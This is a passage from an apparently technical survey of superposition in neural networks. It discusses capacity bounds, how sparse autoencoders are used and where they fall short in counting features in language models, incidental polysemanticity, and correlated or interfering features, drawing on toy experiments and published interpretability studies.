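In the third row, the construction would need 5.9 million dimensions, whereas giving each of the million features its own would take only one million. With a threshold readout, a layer of width 4,096 could accommodate a thousandfold increase in n at 41 active features, but not a fourfold increase in k. Basis pursuit could still recover 164 active features out of a million.

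### What a transformer layer can read

Each neuron in a transformer layer computes one weighted sum of the activation vector and passes it through a nonlinear function. This is a linear readout with a threshold, so a single layer belongs in the third or fourth column of the table. Elhage and colleagues regard the ease of accessing features this way as a reason for networks to store them as directions. Transformers also rescale the activation vector before the readout, but Vompa points out that this changes the signal and the interference by the same factor.

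Which of the two columns is more realistic depends on the text. Li and colleagues show, for a network that detects pairs of features, that the k² scale returns if an adversary who knows the directions can choose the active features. Ordinary text activates features neither adversarially nor at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so that their interference helps the network read both. Training might also separate features that often occur together but need different treatment. The figures for random directions are therefore a useful reference point for a trained model, but they do not limit what it can achieve.

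A transformer's many layers could in principle carry out joint decoding, with each layer correcting the previous layer's estimates. Vompa cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can implement iterative sparse recovery. The proof concerns what a transformer could do with suitable weights, and Vompa describes the link to real language models as speculative.

An experiment on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, gives some indirect evidence. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and substituted their output for the model's own activations. A standard autoencoder, which finds its directions in a single step, raised the model's loss by 0.100 from a baseline of 1.983. An autoencoder based on matching pursuit with 32 steps raised it by only 0.041, but another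 iterative design, which adjusted all the strengths together, raised it by 0.132 after 16 steps. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large activations in language models, which matching pursuit can remove first. The result suggests that single-step autoencoders miss information the model uses. It does not show that the model's own layers decode iteratively, so it is safer to assume they need the larger width in the fourth column.

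### Bits

Finite precision limits a layer however well it arranges its directions. If each entry of the activation vector lies between −R and R, and the network can distinguish values that are at least δ apart, the number of states it can distinguish is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2R}{\delta}\right)^m$$

Width alone limits nothing in this sense, because a single number with unlimited precision could encode any amount of information. Li and colleagues describe a code that shows what happens when precision is free. Number the features from 1 to n and form the polynomial

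$$P(y)=\prod_{l\ \text{active}}(y-l)^2$$

The polynomial's leading coefficient is always 1, and its other 2k coefficients make up the activation vector. P(i) is zero if feature i is active and at least 1 if it is not. Evaluating a polynomial at a fixed point is linear in its coefficients, so a linear readout with an offset can recover every feature. The code needs 82 dimensions for 41 active features, whether there are a thousand features in total or a trillion. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues does not apply because the code does not store features as a sum of directions.

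The code saves width but needs enormous precision. With a million features, the constant term can approach 10⁴⁹², and the readout has to tell 0 from 1 after adding and subtracting terms of that size. Vompa makes a related point about storing the index numbers of the active features, which also takes only about k dimensions. A small error in an index identifies a different feature, whereas a small error in a sum of directions changes each reading only slightly.

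For features stored as directions, bits do not seem to be scarce. Specifying which 41 of a million features are active takes about 650 bits, and specifying 164 takes about 2,300. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Interference and rounding make many of those unusable, but one reliable bit per dimension would be enough for either set, with some left over to record how strongly each feature is active.

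The bit count also limits how much joint decoders can improve. Identifying which k of n features are active takes at least k log₂(n/k) bits. If each dimension reliably carries a fixed number of bits, the width must grow at least in proportion to k log(n/k), and basis pursuit already achieves that rate.

### Parameters

All the widths above concern the activation vector. A network also needs weights to write features into that vector and read them out. A neuron that reads one feature has m incoming weights, and writing a feature takes another m, so reading or writing n features separately takes about nm weights. For a million features at a width of 4,096, that is 4.1 billion weights for reading and the same number for writing.

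A standard transformer layer has about 12m² weights, or 200 million at this width. Each direction takes m weights to specify, so one layer has enough weights for about 49,000 directions. Reading and writing a million features once each would take all the weights of about 40 such layers. Garg and colleagues similarly note that the next layer makes only as many linear readings as it has neurons, so it cannot extract exponentially many features one by one, even if the activation vector holds them all.

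The estimate nm assumes that the network handles each feature separately, and a network can need fewer weights than that. A single m × m matrix acts on every feature in the vector at once, and the connections that carry the vector past a layer unchanged use no weights. Features with shared structure may need fewer weights too, for example if the direction for "German verb" is the sum of the directions for "German" and "verb". Computing new features from stored ones takes additional parameters.

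Parameters are the resource that matters most for the compression argument. A policy that stores separate responses needs a way to recognise each situation and a way to produce the response. In the simplest design, each case takes one direction to read and one to write. That is 2m weights per case in a model of width m, or 8,192 weights when the width is 4,096. Ten times as many cases would need ten times as many weights but hardly any more width, as long as the number of cases active at once stayed the same.

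### Matching evidence to resources

A high count of features, whether tokens in a vocabulary or directions found by a sparse autoencoder, shows that some directions must overlap. It does not show that the overlap harms the model much, because so many nearly orthogonal directions are available. The count is more relevant to parameters, since the network needs weights to use each feature, but how many it needs depends on how much structure the features share.

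Measured overlaps are also hard to interpret. When features greatly outnumber the m dimensions, the Welch bound puts the smallest possible typical overlap near 1/√m, but random directions also produce overlaps of about this size. Finding this value in a trained model therefore cannot show whether training did much to reduce interference. Unusually small overlaps between features that often occur together would be better evidence that it did.

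Whether interference makes width scarce depends on how many features are active at once and how accurately later layers have to read them. A linear probe, which predicts a feature from a weighted sum of the activations, would score poorly on the two rare features that share one dimension, although a ReLU reads them well. A poor score may therefore mean only that the probe was too simple.

Widening a model and measuring its loss directly tests whether some constraint limits performance, but it relaxes several constraints at once. Doubling the width m halves the variance of the interference for a given k. It also doubles the bits in the activation vector and the number of weights available to read each feature, and it quadruples the size of every square weight matrix. If the loss falls, any of these changes could be responsible. Adding neurons or layers at a fixed width would separate the effect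 of parameters from the effect of interference in the activation vector. Lowering the precision of the activations would test whether bits are scarce.

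## Evidence that language models hold more features than dimensions

In the toy models, the experimenter chooses n. In a language model n is unknown, so researchers have to infer it from the model's weights, the behaviour of its neurons, or directions that a second network extracts from its activations. They can compare n with two widths in a transformer. The first is the width of the residual stream, the activation vector that passes from layer to layer. The second is the number of neurons inside each layer, which take that vector as input and add their results back to it.

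### The language-model head

A language model's last layer, the language-model head, is a matrix with one row of m weights for each token in the vocabulary, where m is the model's width. To score a token, the model takes the dot product of the final activation vector and that token's row. Because the vocabulary is much larger than m, the rows cannot all be orthogonal, however the model was trained.

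This overlap shows that n exceeds m only if each token counts as a separate feature. Tokens might instead be combinations of fewer features. Sixteen yes-or-no features have 65,536 combinations, so a layer with 16 perpendicular directions could give each of 50,000 tokens its own code by setting every feature to +1 or −1. Suppose each row of the head is one of these codes. When the final activation vector matches a token's code, that token scores 16 and no other token scores more than 14. The head can then pick out any single token, and many of its rows overlap heavily even though each underlying feature has its own dimension.

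Sixteen dimensions would be far too few in practice, because a model often has to give high scores to several tokens at once. Two tokens with opposite codes can never both be likely, since their scores are always opposite. But the example shows that rows can overlap even when there are fewer features than dimensions. It doesn't show how much the rows of real models overlap, or how that changes with size.

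We also learn little about inner layers from the head. Its only input is the final activation vector, and a layer in the middle of the model need not hold a score for every token. That layer may hold many features that correspond to no single token, but we can't infer how many from the size of the vocabulary.

### Compound words in a few neurons

Linear probes for chosen properties of the text provide evidence from inner layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) restricted each probe to a few neurons, so that a successful probe would show where the model represents the property. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

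Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for superposition in compound words. A model receives "social security" as two tokens, but the pair means something that neither word means alone, so an early layer has to recognise the combination. They tested 21 such pairs, and for each one found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the pair from either word with a different partner. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at its strongest responses would have been misleading, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

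Three neurons from the same layer together identify "social security" reliably, although no single neuron does. Each of the three fires on "social security" and on many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Those other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens. This is the behavior expected of a layer in superposition.

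Word pairs suit superposition particularly well because only one pair can end at any given position in a text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, but no two are active at the same position, so they avoid the interference that joint activity causes.

Gurnee and colleagues present this as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model, but it does not establish that the model has more features than dimensions. Twenty-one pairs are far fewer than the roughly 12,000 neurons in even the smallest model. The polysemanticity of the neurons does not establish it either, as the example of the two rotated features showed.

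Counting the responses in two ways shows what further measurement would settle it. Suppose that the average neuron responds to r features and the average feature activates s neurons. The number of neuron–feature pairs is then both mr and ns, so

$$\frac{n}{m}=\frac{r}{s}$$

For the rotated pair, r and s are both 2, so there are as many features as neurons. There are more features than neurons only if r is larger than s. In the early layers, r seems to be very large, because a wide variety of phrases activate each neuron. But s may be large too, because many neurons responded to each compound word, and the three that are enough to identify it may not be the only ones. The compound-word experiment makes r > s plausible, but it doesn't measure either average.

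A probe can also need several neurons for a reason unrelated to superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe would need all three, even though each neuron had only one meaning. This explanation does not fit "social security", because its neurons respond to unrelated phrases and not to parts of its meaning. It does limit what one can conclude from the number of neurons in a successful probe.

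The weights also provide some support. A neuron that has to respond to a few features out of a crowded set needs large incoming weights and a strongly negative offset, so that only a close match makes it fire. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text or Go code. In the smallest model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average. The toy models predict this kind of division between neurons that share features and neurons dedicated to one.

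### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the features that a researcher thought to test. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of strengths, one for each of its latents, and its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild x as a sum of directions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

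Each latent i has a strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$ of length 1. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to reduce the average of

$$|x-\hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero on any one input. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction matches a feature the model uses.

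Sparsity makes this possible. In the triangle example, sparse inputs mostly activate one feature at a time, so the nonzero activation vectors lie mainly along three rays, which a sparse autoencoder with three latents could find.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The paper trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream. It replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k strongest latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude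 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million latents.

| Source | Width of the layer | Latents in the largest dictionary | Latents that stopped firing | How well the dictionary replaces the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 512 | 131,072 | Not comparable | Keeps 94.5% of the layer's reduction in loss |
| Gao and colleagues | Unpublished | 16 million | 7% | Loss matches a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation |
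| Templeton and colleagues | Unpublished | 34 million | 65% | Explains at least 65% of the variance |

About 12 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary remained live. Even if the model were 100,000 dimensions wide, many times wider than the layers considered so far, it would have about 120 live latents per dimension.

Many latents have clear meanings. One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds in the same way. Removing the latent's contribution makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model uses this direction. Templeton and colleagues also found a latent for errors in computer code. When they artificially raised its strength, the model produced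 an error message for code that had no error.

### Why a dictionary's size is not a count

The researcher fixes the number of latents in a dictionary, such as 34 million, before training. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly using a single latent for each, because it would have a latent for every possible direction. Researchers would learn nothing from such a dictionary about the structure of the activations.

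The number of live latents is not a reliable count of a model's features either, because it depends heavily on the training method. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries without steps to keep latents alive, up to 90 per cent of them died. Changes to the starting weights and the training loss cut that share to 7 per cent in their largest dictionary. The count of about 12 million live latents for Claude's middle layer therefore doesn't show that the layer ran out of features at that number.

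Templeton and colleagues also found signs that their dictionaries were too small. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the training text. The chance that it had one passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues did not estimate the true number of features, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

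Researchers also partly choose the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues set it directly, and Templeton and colleagues influenced it through the penalty, which left fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Putting either figure from a dictionary into the capacity formulas as if it were a measurement would therefore be a mistake.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide one latent into several more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest Claude dictionary became two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionary may separate features that the smaller one had merged, or it may have separate latents for combinations of the same few features.

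The penalty on total latent strength favors giving a combination of features its own latent. Suppose a layer represents the word "the" and mathematical text along two perpendicular directions. When both features are active at strength 1, rebuilding the vector with one latent for each takes a total strength of 2. A single latent for "the" in mathematical text, pointing midway between the two directions, rebuilds the same vector at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Given enough latents, training will therefore tend to assign one to each common combination. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

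Splitting of this kind could greatly inflate a count of features. Pairing 3,500 words with 3,500 contexts gives more than 12 million combinations, as many as the live latents in the largest Claude dictionary. But a layer of width 7,000 could represent all of them without superposition, using one direction for each word and one for each context.

Bricken and colleagues favour the view that the model's real features form tight clusters of similar directions, and that the finer latents are closer to those features. They have some evidence that the finer distinctions matter. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit latent gives digits much lower scores as the next token, which makes sense because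 the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one. The model evidently uses the distinction, but a latent that only combined "base64" with "digit" would have the combined effects of both, so different effects do not prove that the model has a separate feature. A better test would compare the activation vector for the combination with the sum of the vectors for its parts. If they match, the combination adds no feature to the count. They can differ in a layer of neurons, because the ReLU can compute something new from two properties together.

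A related problem, called absorption, occurs when a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. The Arabic-script latent looks like an example. It failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", and another latent for Arabic script was active in exactly those places. If a prefix always appears in Arabic script, using one latent for both pieces of information is sparser than using two. Absorption need not change the number of latents much, but it means that a clearly labeled latent may cover only part of the feature it seems to represent.

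### Features that are not single directions

The method also assumes that every feature is one direction with a variable strength. Suppose a model represented the time of day as a point on a circle in two dimensions. A dictionary that could use only one latent at a time would have to place latents around the circle. Twelve evenly spaced latents would leave at most 6.7 per cent of the vector's squared length unexplained, and a hundred would leave at most 0.1 per cent. Adding latents would always reduce the error, so a large dictionary could use a hundred latents, or 50 per dimension, for a single two-dimensional feature.

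If a hundred latents together represent one continuous feature, such as time, the reconstruction error would not distinguish them from a hundred separate features. Examining the latents together might reveal the difference, because neighbouring directions would correspond to neighbouring times. The compound-word evidence avoids this problem, since a phrase is either present or absent, but Gurnee and colleagues were not confident that their results would carry over to continuous features.

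### The part that dictionaries do not explain

Even very large dictionaries leave some of the activations unexplained. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the reconstruction error on GPT-4 from the total number of latents and the number active at once. With 128 active latents and a dictionary of 16 million, the formula gives an error of about 23 per cent of the variance. It also implies that about 18 percentage points of that error would remain however large the dictionary became. That cannot hold indefinitely, since an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything, but within the range they studied, adding latents reduced only part of the error.

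The unexplained part could contain many rare features, in which case the dictionaries underestimate n. Gao and colleagues also suggest that it could contain other kinds of structure, or just noise. A large unexplained part could therefore mean that n is much larger, or that the view of features as directions is partly wrong.

The size of the shortfall also depends on how researchers measure it. Gao and colleagues' dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss when compared with setting the residual stream to zero. They think this figure overstates the dictionary's quality, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the dictionary in place performed like a model trained with a tenth of the computation. A dictionary that loses this much performance cannot be a complete list of the features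 the model uses.

### Dictionaries that are close to random

If a dictionary's latents correspond to a model's features, a dictionary with random directions should do much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and 32 latents per dimension. In one baseline, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, they trained the directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights, which determine the inputs that activate each latent.

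The dictionaries that stayed near their starting points did almost as well as fully trained ones. In one design, they explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the trained version. In another, a language model's descriptions of their latents predicted when the latents would fire with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the trained version. They also matched the trained dictionaries in tests of editing a single fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing related facts.

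However, a dictionary can learn a great deal about the model's features while its directions still count as near their random starting points. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. For comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

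The completely fixed directions are a stricter control. They explained only 58 per cent of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained dictionaries. But in one comparison, where a classifier predicted a concept from a single latent, fixed and trained directions both reached an accuracy of 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Finding a latent for a particular concept is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate feature for it, unless the latent does better than the best match in a random dictionary.

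Korznikov and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each dictionary 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three others recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, the best design recovered 43 per cent and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. In this test, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, so a dictionary can reconstruct the data quite well while missing nearly all the rare features.

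This was a severe test. By the earlier estimates for random directions, even a decoder that already knew the directions would need about 840 dimensions to read 20 active features out of 3,200 with a threshold readout, or about 200 with basis pursuit. One design succeeded, so the directions were still learnable when all features were equally common. But the failures may partly reflect how crowded the data were, and a real model might avoid that much crowding.

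The artificial data always contained 32 features per dimension, so the experiment shows that a dictionary can miss real features. The opposite mistake, finding features that don't exist, matters more for the claim that models hold more features than dimensions. Testing for it would require training a large dictionary on data with no more features than dimensions and counting the convincing but spurious latents. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method.

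### What a controlled count would need

Bricken and colleagues came closest to a controlled count of features, in a layer of 512 neurons. They shuffled the entries within each of the trained model's weight matrices, which kept the individual weights but destroyed what the model had learned, and then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of that dictionary's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained model's richer latents therefore do not come from the statistics of the text alone.

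They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for matching latents. For the median latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary, the closest match in the other model had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. About 2,000 latents, four times the model's 512 neurons, therefore had a counterpart at least that similar and are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But several latents may share the same counterpart, and both models learned from the same text, so combinations such as "the" in mathematics would recur in both. The matches make it likely that the model has more than 512 features, but they don't rule out a smaller set that the dictionaries split into more latents.

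A firmer count would include only latents that outperform a random dictionary of the same size, affect the model's output, recur across training runs, and do not reduce to sums of other latents. None of the large dictionaries described here has such a count. The overlap in the language-model head is certain, but it does not establish how many features there are. The compound words are good evidence that some early layers read features from shared neurons, and the small transformer probably has more features than neurons. For large models, the evidence most naturally suggests that n > m, since their dictionaries contain millions of specific latents and still miss some of what the models have learned. But n > m is unproven, because most latents may be combinations of a few thousand features, and the ratio n/m is unknown.

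## Feature sharing that arises without a shortage of dimensions

Neither polysemantic neurons nor overlapping directions are enough to show that a layer is short of dimensions, because neurons can mix features whose directions do not overlap, and directions can overlap even when the layer has dimensions to spare.

### Mixed neurons without overlapping directions

The example of the rotated pair extends to any number of perpendicular features. If a rotation R turns all their directions together, the overlaps become

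$$(RW)^\top(RW)=W^\top R^\top R\,W=W^\top W$$

which is what they were before. Every feature keeps its full capacity of 1, although each neuron may now respond to thousands of features. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features, and leave neurons out of the definition.

A layer of neurons gives training some reason to line features up with neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains why this may not happen. If two features rarely occur together, mixing them rarely causes an error, so the incentive to separate them is weak and noise in training can swamp it. Some tasks also call for mixing. A small network can multiply two numbers x and y by using

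$$xy=\tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$$

and approximating each square with ReLU neurons. Every neuron then responds to both x and y, although there are only two features and four neurons are enough for a rough approximation. The post's author still expects superposition to cause a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models.

Some apparent mixing may come from words that have several meanings. A neuron that fires on "bank" in passages about rivers and about finance may be responding to the word alone. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work did not check whether the texts that activate a neuron share a word form, and that this confounds measures of superposition.

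### Accidents of the starting weights

Features can also come to share a neuron by chance. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity and show that it occurs even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, describes the mechanism in a small network.

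The network resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many neurons as features and no offsets. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Training also penalises the total activation, which pushes the network to use few neurons for each feature. If $w_{ik}$ is the weight between feature i and neuron k, and β is the strength of the penalty, the loss is

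$$L=\sum_i\Big[(1-|w_i|^2)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2+\beta\sum_k|w_{ik}|\Big]$$

The first two terms are zero if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive overlap. This holds when each feature has its own neuron. It also holds when two features share a neuron with opposite signs, because the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero. The penalty is the same either way, so sharing a neuron has no disadvantage and adding another would not help.

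Which arrangement the network reaches depends on its starting weights:

1. The weights start at random values, so each feature happens to have a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on any other.
2. Reconstruction pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all of them down equally. Weights larger than about β/(1 − |w_i|²) grow and the others shrink. As the direction's length approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until the feature has only one neuron left.
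3. Two features start with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU hides the interference and nothing pushes the features apart.

With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair ends up sharing a neuron with probability 1/(2m), so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this estimate, which falls from 64 shared neurons to four over that range. Reducing it to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

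These features overlap, unlike those in a rotated code. Each member of a pair has a capacity of ½, and no rotation separates them. Of the 256 neurons, 64 represent two features each, 128 represent one each, and about 64 are idle. Someone who examined only the neurons in use would find 256 features in 192 dimensions and might conclude that the layer was full.

The penalty on activations is uncommon in practice, but Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. A more serious limitation is that no two features ever occur together in the training data. A commenter on the preliminary report predicted much less sharing, perhaps none, if features were active independently. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features occur together very rarely, but agreed that the effect needed measuring.

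Some sharing could survive occasional co-occurrence, because the penalty also keeps a pair of features on the same neuron once they share it. Turning one feature by a small angle φ towards an idle neuron increases the penalty in proportion to φ, but reduces the error on inputs with both features only in proportion to φ². For small φ the total loss therefore rises, so gradient descent does not separate the pair. Frequent co-occurrence might still separate the features earlier in training, before each has settled on a single neuron.

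Which features overlap seems to depend on the training data as well as the starting weights. *Signal in the Noise* used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of unrelated features that interfere in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, and found interference patterns common to both. If only the starting weights mattered, separately trained models should have different interfering features.

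### Overlap that helps

Interference between features can contribute to a correct reading. Suppose two features always occur together at the same strength f. A network can represent both in one dimension, using vectors that point the same way and each have length 1/√2. The activation is then √2 f, and both readings are exactly f. Half of each reading comes from the other feature, so without interference each would be only f/2. Because the readings are already exact, a second dimension would not improve them.

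Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, extend this idea to many correlated features. A linear network with m dimensions does best to keep the m principal components of the data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the feature values vary most. If $s_k$ is the variance along the k-th component, the remaining loss is

$$L=\sum_{k>m}s_k$$

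and one more dimension lowers it by $s_{m+1}$. This is the marginal value of width for such a network. It can be tiny even when thousands of features overlap, provided that they vary together closely enough.

To test whether nonlinear networks use correlations in this way, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on real text. The features were the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their two main components, and "Christmas" lined up with "December". The presence of "December" therefore increases the output for "Christmas", but if every month appears, their contributions almost cancel, so the network does not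 produce a false positive for "Christmas". A linear readout explained 98 per cent of the variance in the month features, although no two months had perpendicular directions.

The network's reconstruction of the word "Beatles" depended even more on context. It was very poor when the input contained only that word, but in real passages it explained more than half of the word's variance, because related words, such as the band members' surnames, added to the output for "Beatles". Interference improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of validation passages that contained the word.

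These networks were still short of dimensions. In one that had 800 dimensions for 10,000 words, a linear readout could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. The remaining 5,405 fell into neither group, presumably because the network reconstructed them too poorly. A simpler experiment used twelve features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network copied the circle. With between six and ten, it stored features in opposite pairs. With twelve, enough for every feature, it gave each one its own dimension and the circle disappeared.

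Overlap between correlated features usually does save dimensions, but the network may lose very little by it. The loss also depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on three pairs of features that were always active together but could differ in strength. When each pair was active less than about 5 per cent of the time, all six features kept separate directions. As the pairs became more common, the two features within each pair merged, one pair after another, and the network no longer represented the difference between them.

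When a network represents a few continuous quantities, its vectors can overlap heavily without superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of the 1,000 largest US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear probe fitted to some of the city vectors explained 98 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of the others. When the researchers kept only the part of each vector that encodes the coordinates, accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. Two numbers are enough to locate each city, so the overlap among the thousand city vectors is not evidence of a shortage of dimensions.

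### Interventions that add room

Better evidence of scarcity comes from varying the number of dimensions and observing how the network changes. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) did this with an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each of n classes receives several pieces of evidence, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the evidence linearly into m dimensions, then reads out a score for each class. The researchers looked for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the network's answer but not the correct one.

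When m is smaller than n, evidence for one class also shifts the scores of others, and an attacker can exploit this. The most efficient way to raise class t above class s is to change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

$$w_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$$

The attacks found by gradient search were close to this prediction, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When m equalled n, the network gave the classes perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each attack strength produced no adversarial examples. Each score then depended only on the evidence for its own class, so any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

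In this task, the network's features overlapped because it had too few dimensions, and stopped overlapping when it had enough. The experiment does not show that the overlap raised the training loss much, since the compressed networks were already more than 95 per cent accurate. Adversarial examples combine features in ways that the training data hardly ever do, so an attacker may benefit greatly from an overlap that adds little to the training loss.

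The result was less clear in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers and measured overlap as the average absolute cosine between pairs of class directions.

| Classes | Width of the layer | Average overlap | Overlap of random directions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 58.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 89.3% |
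| 100 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 66.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 70.2% |

Adding width reduced overlap and improved accuracy, as expected if dimensions were scarce. But random directions also overlap less in a wider layer, so geometry alone explains much of the drop. Some overlap remained when the width equalled the number of classes, but for ten classes this doesn't indicate a shortage. A component shared by all the class directions adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't change the classifier's prediction. Without that component, the directions sum to zero, and ten such directions of equal length have an average overlap of at least 1/9, or 0.11, in any number of dimensions. For a hundred classes the same minimum is only 0.01, so it doesn't explain the overlap of 0.06. Visual similarity is a likely explanation, since the directions for similar classes such as "cat" and "dog" were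 closer together than those for less similar classes.

The gain in accuracy also depended on the network. When the experiment was repeated with ResNet-50, an image classifier of a different design, overlap again fell as the layer widened, but accuracy was higher and changed less. Heavy weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also recreated the predicted pattern of attacks in a layer with far more dimensions than classes.

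### Splitting neurons

Widening a network usually adds weights too. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by increasing the number of neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. In their main demonstration, a network receives 32 yes-or-no inputs, arranged in eight clauses of four, and must output yes if all four inputs of any clause are on. They trained a network with eight neurons, then split each neuron in two and divided its inputs between the halves. Splitting duplicates the weights to the output, so they removed the smallest weights to restore the original count. After further training, the unsplit network was 78.7 per cent accurate. The split network reached 99.4 per cent when the split kept each clause's inputs together, and 88.7 per cent when the split was random.

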